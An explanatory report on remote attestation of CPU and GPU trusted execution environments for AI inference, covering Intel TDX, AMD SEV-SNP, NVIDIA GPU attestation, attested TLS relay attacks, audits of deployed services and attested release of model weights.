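# Remote attestation of CPU and GPU trusted execution environments for AI inference

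## What attestation proves and how the chips produce it

In remote attestation, a computer uses a report signed by its processor to prove to a distant party what hardware it is and which software it started. This matters for AI inference (running a trained model to answer requests) because customers of a hosted model cannot tell from the text they receive which model wrote it, what software handled their prompt, or who in the data centre could have read the prompt. Model owners who rent servers have a similar problem, because they must put the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a machine that somebody else administers.

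The user and the model owner both want to use the cloud operator's hardware without trusting the operator. Chip makers offer them the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor and its memory that hardware isolates from the machine's operator, operating system and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP place a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, creating a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), and encrypt its memory with a key the host cannot read. NVIDIA added a matching mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation.

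The attacker in this design is the operator, or anyone who has taken over the operator's systems. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the H100's confidential mode works, since NVIDIA documents little of it. The paper assumes the attacker may control the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, record and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, rewrite the GPU's firmware, or pull the GPU out of its slot. Denial of service is out of scope, because an operator can always switch the machine off. Sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, are also out of scope. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) does list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, such as attacks using an interposer, a circuit board that sits on a memory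 or PCIe connection and observes the traffic. The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on that protection.

Isolation alone is not enough for a remote party, because an operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it is confidential. The remote party needs proof that it can check.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, a signed set of statements about itself. For a confidential VM, the core of the evidence is a set of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the software and configuration the machine loaded. The verifier appraises the evidence by comparing the measurements with known-good reference values and using an endorsement, typically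 a manufacturer's certificate, to establish that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The relying party receives the verifier's result and acts on it under its own policy. In AI inference, the relying party is usually the user's client program or the model owner's key server.

The RFC describes two routes for these messages. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it without parsing it to a verifier and gets a result back. In the passport model, the attester first gets a signed result from the verifier, then shows it to any relying party that asks. The passport model suits a service with many users, because one result serves them all and a client only needs to understand the result's format. However, the attester may hold the result for a while, so the client needs a way to tell how old it is. The background-check model suits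 a model owner who is about to release something valuable and wants to choose the verifier. One program can also act as both verifier and relying party.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is "a choice one makes about another system", from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that bears on that choice. Attestation provides information about trustworthiness. A valid report may describe software that logs every prompt, and a relying party can tell only if it knows what the measured software does.

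### What the CPU signs

On an Intel machine, the TDX module produces the launch measurement, called MRTD. The module is Intel software that runs in a protected processor mode and manages the confidential VMs. According to its specification (Intel, 2025), the hypervisor adds the first memory pages to a new VM, the module measures them, and a final command finalizes the measurement before the VM runs. Those pages typically contain only the virtual BIOS, and most of the VM's code is loaded later, so MRTD identifies the firmware that began the boot but not the operating system or the inference server.

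Four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover what comes afterwards. According to the Linux kernel (2025) documentation, software inside the VM can read MRTD but not write it, while each write to an RTMR "extends" the register with a 48-byte value. The registers start at zero, as enclaive's *Attestation Report* notes in its documentation for customers. Extending follows this rule, in which || means joining two values end to end and the hash is SHA-384:

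new register = hash(old register || hash of the new component)

Suppose a VM loads a bootloader A and then a kernel B. The register goes from 0 to R1 = hash(0 || hash(A)), and then to R2 = hash(R1 || hash(B)). SHA-384 values are 96 hexadecimal digits long, so a toy version is easier to follow. Let each new value be the remainder when three times the old value plus the component's number is divided by 101, with A = 7 and B = 12.

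| What the VM loads | After first component | After second component |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 7 | 3 × 7 + 12 = 33 |
| B, then A | 12 | 3 × 12 + 7 = 43 |
| A, then an altered kernel numbered 13 | 7 | 3 × 7 + 13 = 34 |

Order and content both change the final number. But the toy rule is flawed, because an attacker who first loads malware numbered 50 can then extend the register with 85 and get 33 again (3 × 50 + 85 = 235, which leaves a remainder of 33). With SHA-384, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a value, and software in the VM can only extend an RTMR, never set it. A verifier that receives a log of the components can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the signed value.

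The scheme depends on each stage measuring the next before starting it. If the kernel loads a program without measuring it, the registers contain no record of that program. Likewise, model weights appear in the evidence only if the VM is built to measure them.

Intel hardware turns these registers into evidence in two steps. First, software in the VM requests a report from the TDX module. The report contains the VM's measurements, the module's own measurements, and the report data, which is a value the software chooses. Intel expects this value to be a public key in most cases, so that a client can tie the evidence to a connection. Only the same platform can verify the report's integrity check, so a separate Intel program on that platform, the Quoting Enclave, verifies it and signs a quote with a certified key. The contents can then be verified anywhere. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) names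 the resulting fields, including MRTD, the RTMRs, and the measurements of the TDX module and its signer.

AMD's evidence, the SEV-SNP report, is more compact. A separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, builds and signs the report, which describes the host's security configuration and the VM as launched. It has a 48-byte launch measurement and 64 bytes of report data, as the constants in Debian's *abi.go* show, but no counterpart to the four RTMRs. Attesting the kernel therefore requires including it in the launch measurement or adding another measuring layer inside the VM.

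The signing key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), does part of the work. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) explains that the chip derives it from a secret unique to the device together with the security patch level. Different firmware therefore yields a different key, and AMD issues a certificate for each. Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos (2023), in *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV*, walk a verifier through the checks:

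1. Follow the certificates from AMD's self-signed root key to its signing key, and from there to the VCEK.
2. Compare the chip ID and four version numbers (boot loader, TEE firmware, SNP firmware and microcode) in the VCEK's certificate with those in the report.
3. Check the VCEK's signature on the report.

After AMD fixes a vulnerability, an unpatched machine can still produce a report with a valid signature, so the verifier's policy has to use the version numbers to reject that report.

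### What the GPU signs

An NVIDIA GPU has its own root of trust. The factory burns a private identity key into the fuses of each chip, and according to NVIDIA's H100 white paper, the company then destroys every other copy. After a full reset, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The attestation key signs reports, and the identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Gu and colleagues traced a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. Some of them reach the verifier through the GPU driver, which an attacker may have compromised, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of the root certificate. It also checks with NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

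The report holds 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those versions to fetch two reference integrity manifests, which are signed files of reference values, from NVIDIA. One is for the driver and the other is for the VBIOS, the firmware in the GPU's flash memory. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures, compares each record with its reference value, and passes the GPU only if everything matches. The customer can run this verifier inside the confidential VM or use NVIDIA's cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token. The service also checks a nonce, a random number that shows that the evidence is recent. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the procedure for a single Blackwell GPU is the same as on Hopper.

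The attestation report shows whether the GPU has entered confidential mode, which restricts what the host can access. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16-megabyte window through which a host reads an H100's control registers. They found that 7.94 percent of the fields returned non-zero values with the mode off, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 fields) with it on, when nearly all the rest read as zero. NVIDIA has not published what most of those 1,042 fields do, and the researchers ask it to.

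The report's coverage is narrower than some vendors' pages suggest. A few describe it as measuring the AI model or the CUDA kernels, the programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU, and the heading "Data, code, and model integrity" in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* invites the same reading. NVIDIA's documentation of the manifests lists the measured components:

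- static hardware configuration
- firmware and VBIOS
- hardware initialization states
- runtime states of the GPU
- the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- signed proprietary data used in the attestation

The list includes neither the model nor CUDA kernels. "Runtime states" is vague, and the manifests label their entries by number, so an outsider cannot tell what each record represents. But NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, so they cannot contain reference values for weights that a customer loads later. Gu and colleagues likewise describe records of firmware and configuration, but none of the workload.

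NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver, which runs on the CPU, even though it uses measurements labelled "driver". In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

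### Why the GPU's evidence needs the CPU's

When that unmeasured driver starts, it performs a key exchange with the GPU, and both sides use the resulting shared secret to derive every key for the link between them. Gu and colleagues list 44 derived keys on the H100, of which 32 protect bulk copies between CPU and GPU. The keys protect the weights and prompts as they cross an untrusted PCIe connection. A doctored driver could give these keys to the operator while a genuine GPU running genuine firmware continued to produce valid attestation reports.

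Only the CPU's evidence can rule this out, by showing that the confidential VM started from an image containing the right driver. The VM also controls whether the GPU is used, since it requests the GPU's report, has it verified and then sets the GPU to its ready state. Intel (2026) says that a GPU on its own "is not a complete TEE" and recommends composite attestation, which means checking both sets of evidence as one chain. In RFC 9334's terms, the machine is a composite device and the VM is its lead attester, which gathers the GPU's evidence and passes it on.

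With Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, the client software collects a TDX quote and the GPU's report and sends both to Intel. Intel verifies the quote, forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Customers can choose a local GPU verifier instead, though it still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and revocation status. NVIDIA's blog post differs from Intel's description, saying that NVIDIA's service also checks the CPU's measurements. Intel's description is more detailed, and a relying party would be unwise to treat a passing NVIDIA token as proof that anyone has checked the CPU.

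Either way, the chain ends in keys that the manufacturers made and certified. Census Labs, a security firm that evaluated such a deployment, found that the core attestation flows worked as expected. It also found that outsiders could not verify the firmware trust anchors and that quote signing concentrates trust in the vendors.

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference avoid that dependence. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produces that answer from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof by calculation, without a trusted chip. Unlike the GPU report, the proof covers the model's own computation. But producing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, whereas confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent in NVIDIA's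 tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The proof also doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, who has to read it to run the model.

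## Checking an inference service before sending it a prompt

The user's client program has to finish its checks before the prompt leaves the device, since nobody can take a prompt back afterwards. The procedure has six steps:

1. The client sends the service a random nonce, and the service returns fresh evidence that includes it.
2. The client, or a verifier it trusts, follows the CPU's and the GPU's signatures back to the manufacturers' root keys and checks for revoked certificates.
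3. It rejects firmware below a minimum version, and any machine in debug mode, which can let the host read a confidential VM's memory.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values derived from published code.
5. It confirms that the attested machine holds the private key for the connection, usually by finding the matching public key in the report data.
6. It encrypts the prompt for that machine and sends it.

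Step 4 needs some protection against the operator, who could otherwise publish the measurement of any software as the reference value. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and so the same measurement. An operator could still publish clean code but serve a doctored version to one targeted user. A transparency log, an append-only record of approved software that outsiders can inspect, makes this harder. If clients accept only logged measurements, the operator has to record the doctored version where researchers may find it.

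### One service with two paths

The AI company Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, a hosted inference service that runs on confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. The customer runs a proxy program that performs the checks. As Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains, the route depends on the CPU:

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model in RFC 9334 | Background check | Passport |
| Who appraises the evidence | The customer's proxy, with NVIDIA's service for the GPU | Intel Trust Authority, which issues a signed token |
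| How the proxy knows the result is recent | It sends a new nonce each time it fetches the service's key | The token expires after a few minutes |
| Where the reference values come from | Signed policy releases that the proxy downloads | A policy registered with Intel, whose name and hash appear in the token |

On both routes, the VM generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in the report data. The proxy encrypts each request with that public key using Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a protocol that lets intermediaries such as Cohere's load balancer forward requests without being able to read them.

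The SEV-SNP route gives the customer more control because NVIDIA is the only outside verifier. The TDX route adds Intel's attestation service, although a TDX customer already depends on Intel for the chip. Intel also offers quotes showing that the attestation service's components ran unmodified inside Intel enclaves.

Cohere publishes the policies in a public repository. On the SEV-SNP route, the proxy installs a release only if its signature ties it to the expected publishing process and a public log. The company describes the VM image, container policy and workload as open source and reproducible. Cohere's *Security Model* states that some firmware and virtual-device components are closed source, and that encryption does not hide the timing and size of requests or which model the customer calls.

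### Mistakes that leave the signature valid

The security firm Trail of Bits audited a comparable system, Meta's Private Processing, before its launch. The system lets WhatsApp users summarize messages with AI models that run on AMD CPUs and NVIDIA H100s. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Several were errors in one of the six steps.

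Meta's evidence originally contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into a single TEE once could save its report and TLS keys and use them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from the client's opening TLS message in the evidence. The client also relied on the firmware version number in the report, which compromised old firmware can falsify. It now reads the version from AMD's certificate for the signing key.

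Even a client that followed the whole procedure would not have detected attacks through two other flaws, because the evidence would still have matched the reference values. Meta's VM loaded environment variables after the measurement, so an insider could have used LD_PRELOAD to insert a malicious library. The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, in which the hypervisor describes the available hardware to the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device to gain access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the variables, and a custom bootloader verifies the tables. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unresolved.

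### Which model is answering

A user may also want to confirm that the provider is running the advertised model rather than a cheaper one. The evidence shows this only if the VM measures the weights. Cohere lists the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy among its measured items. It does not list the weights, though they would be covered if they were part of a measured container image.

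One solution is for the VM to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to its evidence. A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, so hashing it at an assumed 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. This delay hardly matters for a server that runs for days, but it matters more if the operator starts extra servers whenever traffic rises.

Alternatively, the provider can build a hash tree. It splits the file into blocks (about 34 million at 4 KB each), hashes every block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats until one root hash remains. If the VM image contains the root hash, the boot measurement covers it and identifies the model from the start. The VM then checks each block against the tree as it reads it. Linux implements this for disks as dm-verity.

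A hash tree removes the separate pass over the weights before the model can start, and lets several processor cores share the checking. It reduces the total work little, if at all, because the GPU needs all the weights and the VM must therefore check every block. Each new version of the weights also changes the tree's root, and with it the VM's reference value, whereas hashing at load lets one VM image serve any model. With either method, the VM must check the copy it uses, or the host could swap the file between the check and the load.

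*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests models running on Intel TDX and an H100. For each answer, the VM hashes the prompt, the model, the tokenizer (which converts text into the units the model reads) and the response. It places these hashes in the report data and includes the GPU's attestation result. This gives the user evidence that links a particular answer to particular weights, much as a zero-knowledge proof would, but the user has to trust the hardware.

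The cost depends on how often the VM hashes the model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model:

| | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Hashing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 15 s | 43 s | 27 s |
| Session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 28 s |

Generating the CPU's and GPU's evidence took less than a second in both cases. Hashing took nearly all the remaining time, but a service could do it once at start-up if it then kept the weights in protected memory. At the measured speed of only about 0.55 GB per second, hashing the 140 GB model would take more than four minutes rather than 70 seconds.

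A hash is useful only to someone who knows which model it stands for. Users can download an open-weight model and hash it themselves, but not a proprietary one. For proprietary models, PAL\*M can attest an evaluation. The VM runs a benchmark and produces evidence that ties the score to the model's hash. A user who later sees the same hash next to an answer knows how that model scored without seeing the weights. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, producing the evidence took between 0.9 and 2.5 percent of the running time when the test data fitted in memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot use side channels or physically tamper with the hardware.

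### Who is at the other end of the connection

A client can receive evidence that is genuine, recent and correct in every measurement while connected to a different machine from the one the evidence describes. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by tying the evidence to the encrypted connection, but researchers have found two kinds of attack on it.

In a diversion attack, the client connects to the wrong machine. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes an attacker who has obtained the attestation key of any one machine and redirects connections meant for a particular provider to that machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports such attacks on two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard. Both send attestation evidence instead of the certificate that normally proves a website's name. The client learns that an apparently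 genuine machine runs the right code, but not whose machine it is.

A provider can reduce the risk by sending an ordinary certificate as well, or by limiting which chips a client accepts. Meta publishes the identities of its authorized hosts in an external log. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes also giving the client proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organization.

In a relay attack, an attacker sits between the client and the genuine machine and passes on the machine's evidence. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), describes two versions. In one, which requires no stolen key, the report data contains only the client's nonce. The attacker accepts the client's connection, opens another to the genuine machine and sends it the same nonce. The machine returns valid evidence, the attacker forwards it, and the client sends its prompt to the attacker.

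Adding the server's public key to the report data blocks that attack, because the attacker lacks the matching private key. The protection fails if the private key leaks, for instance through a software bug or because another system supplied the key to the VM and kept a copy. The attacker can then impersonate the server using the real server's evidence.

Sardar and colleagues analysed seven such bindings with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. All seven include the evidence in the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. In TLS 1.3 the client and server first compute a shared secret, then derive keys for the rest of the handshake, and finally derive the keys that encrypt application data such as a prompt. A binding protects the prompt fully only if it ties the evidence to those last keys. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake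 Attestation Considered Harmful*, gives the results:

| Content of the report data | Tied to shared secret | Tied to handshake keys | Tied to application keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| Server's public key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | No | No | No |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's first message) | Yes | No | No |
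| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

The work led to a published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, according to its entry in the public OSV vulnerability database (*CVE-2026-33697*, 2026). The flaw is hard to exploit because the attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a transient-execution attack, which exploits how processors run instructions ahead of time. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, reports that Cocos has since adopted a design that ties the attestation evidence to the handshake keys.

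Edgeless Systems published an advisory for its product Contrast in July 2026, with a severity of 7.4. Sardar also lists Meta's Private Processing as vulnerable, saying it binds evidence only to the client's TLS nonce. But Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes report data that covers both the nonce and the server's public key. If the system works this way, the simple relay attack fails and an attacker needs the private key. Sardar's disclosure timeline records acknowledgements from several vendors but none from Meta.

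The severity of the remaining problem depends on that key. *TEE Anchor* separates robust bindings, which cover session data such as the server's certificate, from weak ones that cover only a nonce. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, agrees that bindings to a public key assume the private key stays secret. An attacker who can extract a key from a VM's memory can probably extract prompts too, so the relay may add little. This argument is strongest where the VM makes a new key for every connection, as Meta describes, because a stolen key is then useless for the next one. If the key lasts for days, one theft lets the attacker impersonate the service until the key changes, without breaking into the machine again. Cohere's service has the same dependence because it encrypts prompts to an attested key, which the company says it rotates.

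*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) narrows the gap by tying the evidence to the random share that the server contributes to the current connection's key exchange. Sardar favours attesting after the handshake instead. The client and server each compute a value from the finished connection's keys, and the server's VM puts its value in the report data. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different keys, so the value in the evidence won't match the one the client computed. Trail of Bits also recommends this approach. However, Sardar co-authored the proposed standard, and the abstract for Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes its formal analysis as still under way.

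### What outsiders can check at Apple, Meta and Google

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Until June 2026 it ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google Cloud, using Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

Two of the measures address weaknesses described above. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, which should make it harder to slip in a machine from elsewhere. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a forged Intel quote alone should not be enough to pass off altered software in those components.

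Apple also committed to publishing all the binaries, providing research tools and giving researchers access to live machines through its bug bounty programme. Outsiders could then hash a published binary, compare it with the attested measurement and study how it behaves. Binaries are harder to study than source code, and Apple alone decides which software its devices accept. These commitments go further than Meta's, but in June Apple was still phasing in the protections over a summer preview and had promised the updated security guide for later in the year.

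Meta's clients check the evidence against a log run by Cloudflare. Meta describes it as a simple log, without the hash tree that would let outsiders verify that nobody has altered past entries, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare on that point. Meta releases binaries to "eligible researchers", and Trail of Bits found that fully reproducing the VM images remained difficult. The models and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) stay private. The log contains their hashes, which can show that Meta is not giving one user a special version but do not reveal what the prompts say.

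A WhatsApp client also does not appraise the GPU directly. It verifies the machine that coordinates requests, and that machine's measured software verifies the machines that run the models. Each model machine checks its own GPU at boot and shuts down if the check fails. The user therefore relies on Meta's code for part of step 2.

Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's TPU accelerators. It does not use NVIDIA's attestation, and Google designs the accelerators, writes the software and operates the data centre, so an outside root of trust is harder to provide than in Apple's arrangement.

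None of these arrangements shows that the attested code is harmless. Cohere acknowledges that any software inside the TEE can see the customer's plaintext, and publishes its source for that reason. Trail of Bits found the flaws in Private Processing by reviewing and testing the system. Comparing hashes would not have revealed them, because the vulnerable software was what Meta intended to run.

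## Releasing model weights only to attested machines

A model owner who releases weights to the wrong machine loses more than a user who sends it a prompt, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a machine must decrypt them to run the model, and that machine often belongs to another company.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a design for three parties who do not trust one another. The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, who sends the prompts, wants to hide the inputs and outputs. The service provider supplies the hardware and wants to assure the other two that it cannot read the model or the data. A system can also protect only the model or only the data.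 For example, if the provider decrypts the user's connection before passing the prompts into the TEE, the provider can read the prompts but not the weights.

The program inside the TEE is a generic loader that receives the encrypted weights separately. Anyone holding the image could reverse-engineer it, so it contains no secrets, and all three parties can inspect it. If the model owner alone builds the image, the data owner cannot rule out a hidden function that copies prompts. If the service provider builds it, the model owner cannot rule out one that copies the weights. A reproducible build lets each party check the image for itself.

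In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture for a harder case, in which an enterprise customer runs a provider's proprietary model on its own premises. The customer is then also the host, so the provider has to protect the weights from the customer's administrators.

### How the key reaches the machine

Both designs use attested key release, which means handing over a decryption key only to a machine whose evidence passes a set policy:

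1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key. A key management service (KMS), a server that uses keys on request without revealing them, holds the second key. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The operator starts the confidential VM from the agreed image and assigns it a GPU.
3. The VM generates a new key pair and collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, including the public key and the verifier's nonce.
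4. The verifier appraises the evidence against the owner's release policy.
5. The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the VM's public key and sends it.
6. The VM recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
7. The GPU driver encrypts the weights again for the link to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own protected memory.

The host carries all these messages but cannot use the data key, because it lacks the VM's private key.

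For example, a policy might accept only image 5 on firmware version 12 or later. A VM running image 5 on version 12 would get the key, but a VM running image 5 on version 11 or image 4 on version 12 would not. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* also lists disabled security features, revoked certificates and an unapproved GPU state as grounds for refusal.

After step 7 the weights are no longer encrypted. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), citing Gu and colleagues, explains that the GPU does not encrypt the contents of its memory but protects them with access controls. Host software cannot get past those controls, but they would not stop someone who could physically read the memory chips.

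### Who can still take the weights

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the architecture stops a host administrator from reading the VM's memory and an attacker from pulling unencrypted weights off a disk. It also protects against staff with privileged access to the hypervisor, storage, network or data centre. On an ordinary server, any of these people might copy the model.

The same document excludes vulnerable inference code, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels and physical attacks. It also excludes a malicious image from the model provider, which threatens the customer's data more than the weights.

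The key-release administrator matters most, because anyone who can edit the policy can approve a machine of their own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and grants themselves permission to decrypt. No attestation fails, because the new rule does not ask for any. How easily this can happen depends on where the KMS runs:

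| Location of the KMS | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Built-in support for attestation policies | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can bypass the policy |
| A server the model owner controls | Nobody can change the policy through the cloud account | The owner has to build a secure KMS, appraise evidence correctly and protect an outside connection |
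| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, especially where the TEE has no lasting storage |

In NVIDIA's flow, the model provider loads its keys into an "on-prem KMS". If the customer administers that KMS, it may be able to release the keys to itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that software-enforced policies give the model owner no real assurance when another party controls the KMS. They suggest logging every decryption and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

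An attacker can also exploit an old image that the policy still accepts. If image 4 in the example above has a known flaw, the attacker can start it, obtain the key legitimately, and then use the flaw to read the weights. The owner therefore has to remove a retired image from the policy as well as from its servers. Whoever signs new images could also gain access to the weights, as could an attacker who compromises the computers that build them.

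Even an approved, current image contains a lot of code that can access the weights, including the Linux kernel, libraries such as PyTorch, and the inference server. A bug in how that server parses requests could let an outside user run code in the same environment as the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every unnecessary component and network port.

Some deployments trust more people by design. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary in this mode, but the developer's host software and administrators remain trusted, so the mode does not protect a developer from its own staff.

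No key-release policy prevents a customer from copying the model's behavior. A customer can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. This works even though the weights never leave the TEE and the attestation evidence is correct throughout. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include resistance to reverse-engineering and extraction among their requirements, but attestation does not provide it. The model's owner needs other measures, such as usage limits and monitoring for suspicious query patterns, which are harder to apply when the model runs on the customer's premises.

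Companies have begun to standardize release policies. Pogorelec (2026) reports on one such standard, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. The manifest's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence, so it does not yet show that the scheme works with real chips.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the research organization RAND defined five security levels for model weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and cover attackers from state-sponsored groups up to the most capable nation-states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, the report strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, where available, on three conditions:

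- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed.

NVIDIA's reference architecture does not satisfy the first condition because its threat model excludes physical attacks. A separate KMS does not satisfy the second. The architecture can satisfy the third if the parties audit the image. Attested key release on current hardware therefore does not meet RAND's 2024 standard for SL4, although it is a clear improvement over giving the host the weights.

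RAND's later guidance is less specific. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a security guide, lists Intel TDX and AMD SEV among off-the-shelf options without assigning them to a security level. It also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". NVIDIA does not claim this for its architecture, and the attacks published since 2025 contradict it.

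Protection during inference also does not cover the earlier stages of a model's development. If the developer trains a model on ordinary servers, unencrypted weights exist there before anyone encrypts them for release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies or moving training into a TEE. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for equivalent protection during post-training, when developers fine-tune a model and adjust its behaviour.

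### Models that need several GPUs

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. A Blackwell B300 GPU has 288 GB of memory, so the weights alone need four of them. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's high-speed NVLink connections, which run through switch chips called NVSwitches. This traffic reveals information about the prompts and the model, so it needs protection too.

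On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode gives one tenant the whole group of connected GPUs, usually eight. The connection between them is private because no other tenant uses it. NVIDIA has made the mode generally available, but a tenant who needs only two GPUs must still take the full group.

Blackwell encrypts the NVLink traffic and lets tenants share a server. On a B300 server, the operator can create confidential partitions of 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs. Yin and Wang tested this with two tenants at once, each with two GPUs. Each tenant saw only its own pair, and the GPUs in a two-GPU partition exchanged data at 510 GB per second. A bug in the host software prevented Yin and Wang from running workloads on all eight B300s. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models on eight B200s in confidential mode.

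Attestation does not yet cover everything that connects the GPUs. Before a tenant's VM starts, a host program called Fabric Manager sets up the partition and writes the switches' routing tables, which determine where traffic can go. Yin and Wang found in mid-2026 that a tenant could check the CPU's evidence, each GPU's report and the apparent health of the connection, but not which version of Fabric Manager was running, how the operator had configured it, or what the routing tables contained.

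The model owner therefore has to trust the host for part of the system. The evidence does not show that the routes are correct, though encryption should prevent another tenant from reading misrouted traffic. Yin and Wang propose running Fabric Manager in its own attested VM and signing the routing tables. Until that is done, a single GPU gives the owner more complete evidence than a partition does.

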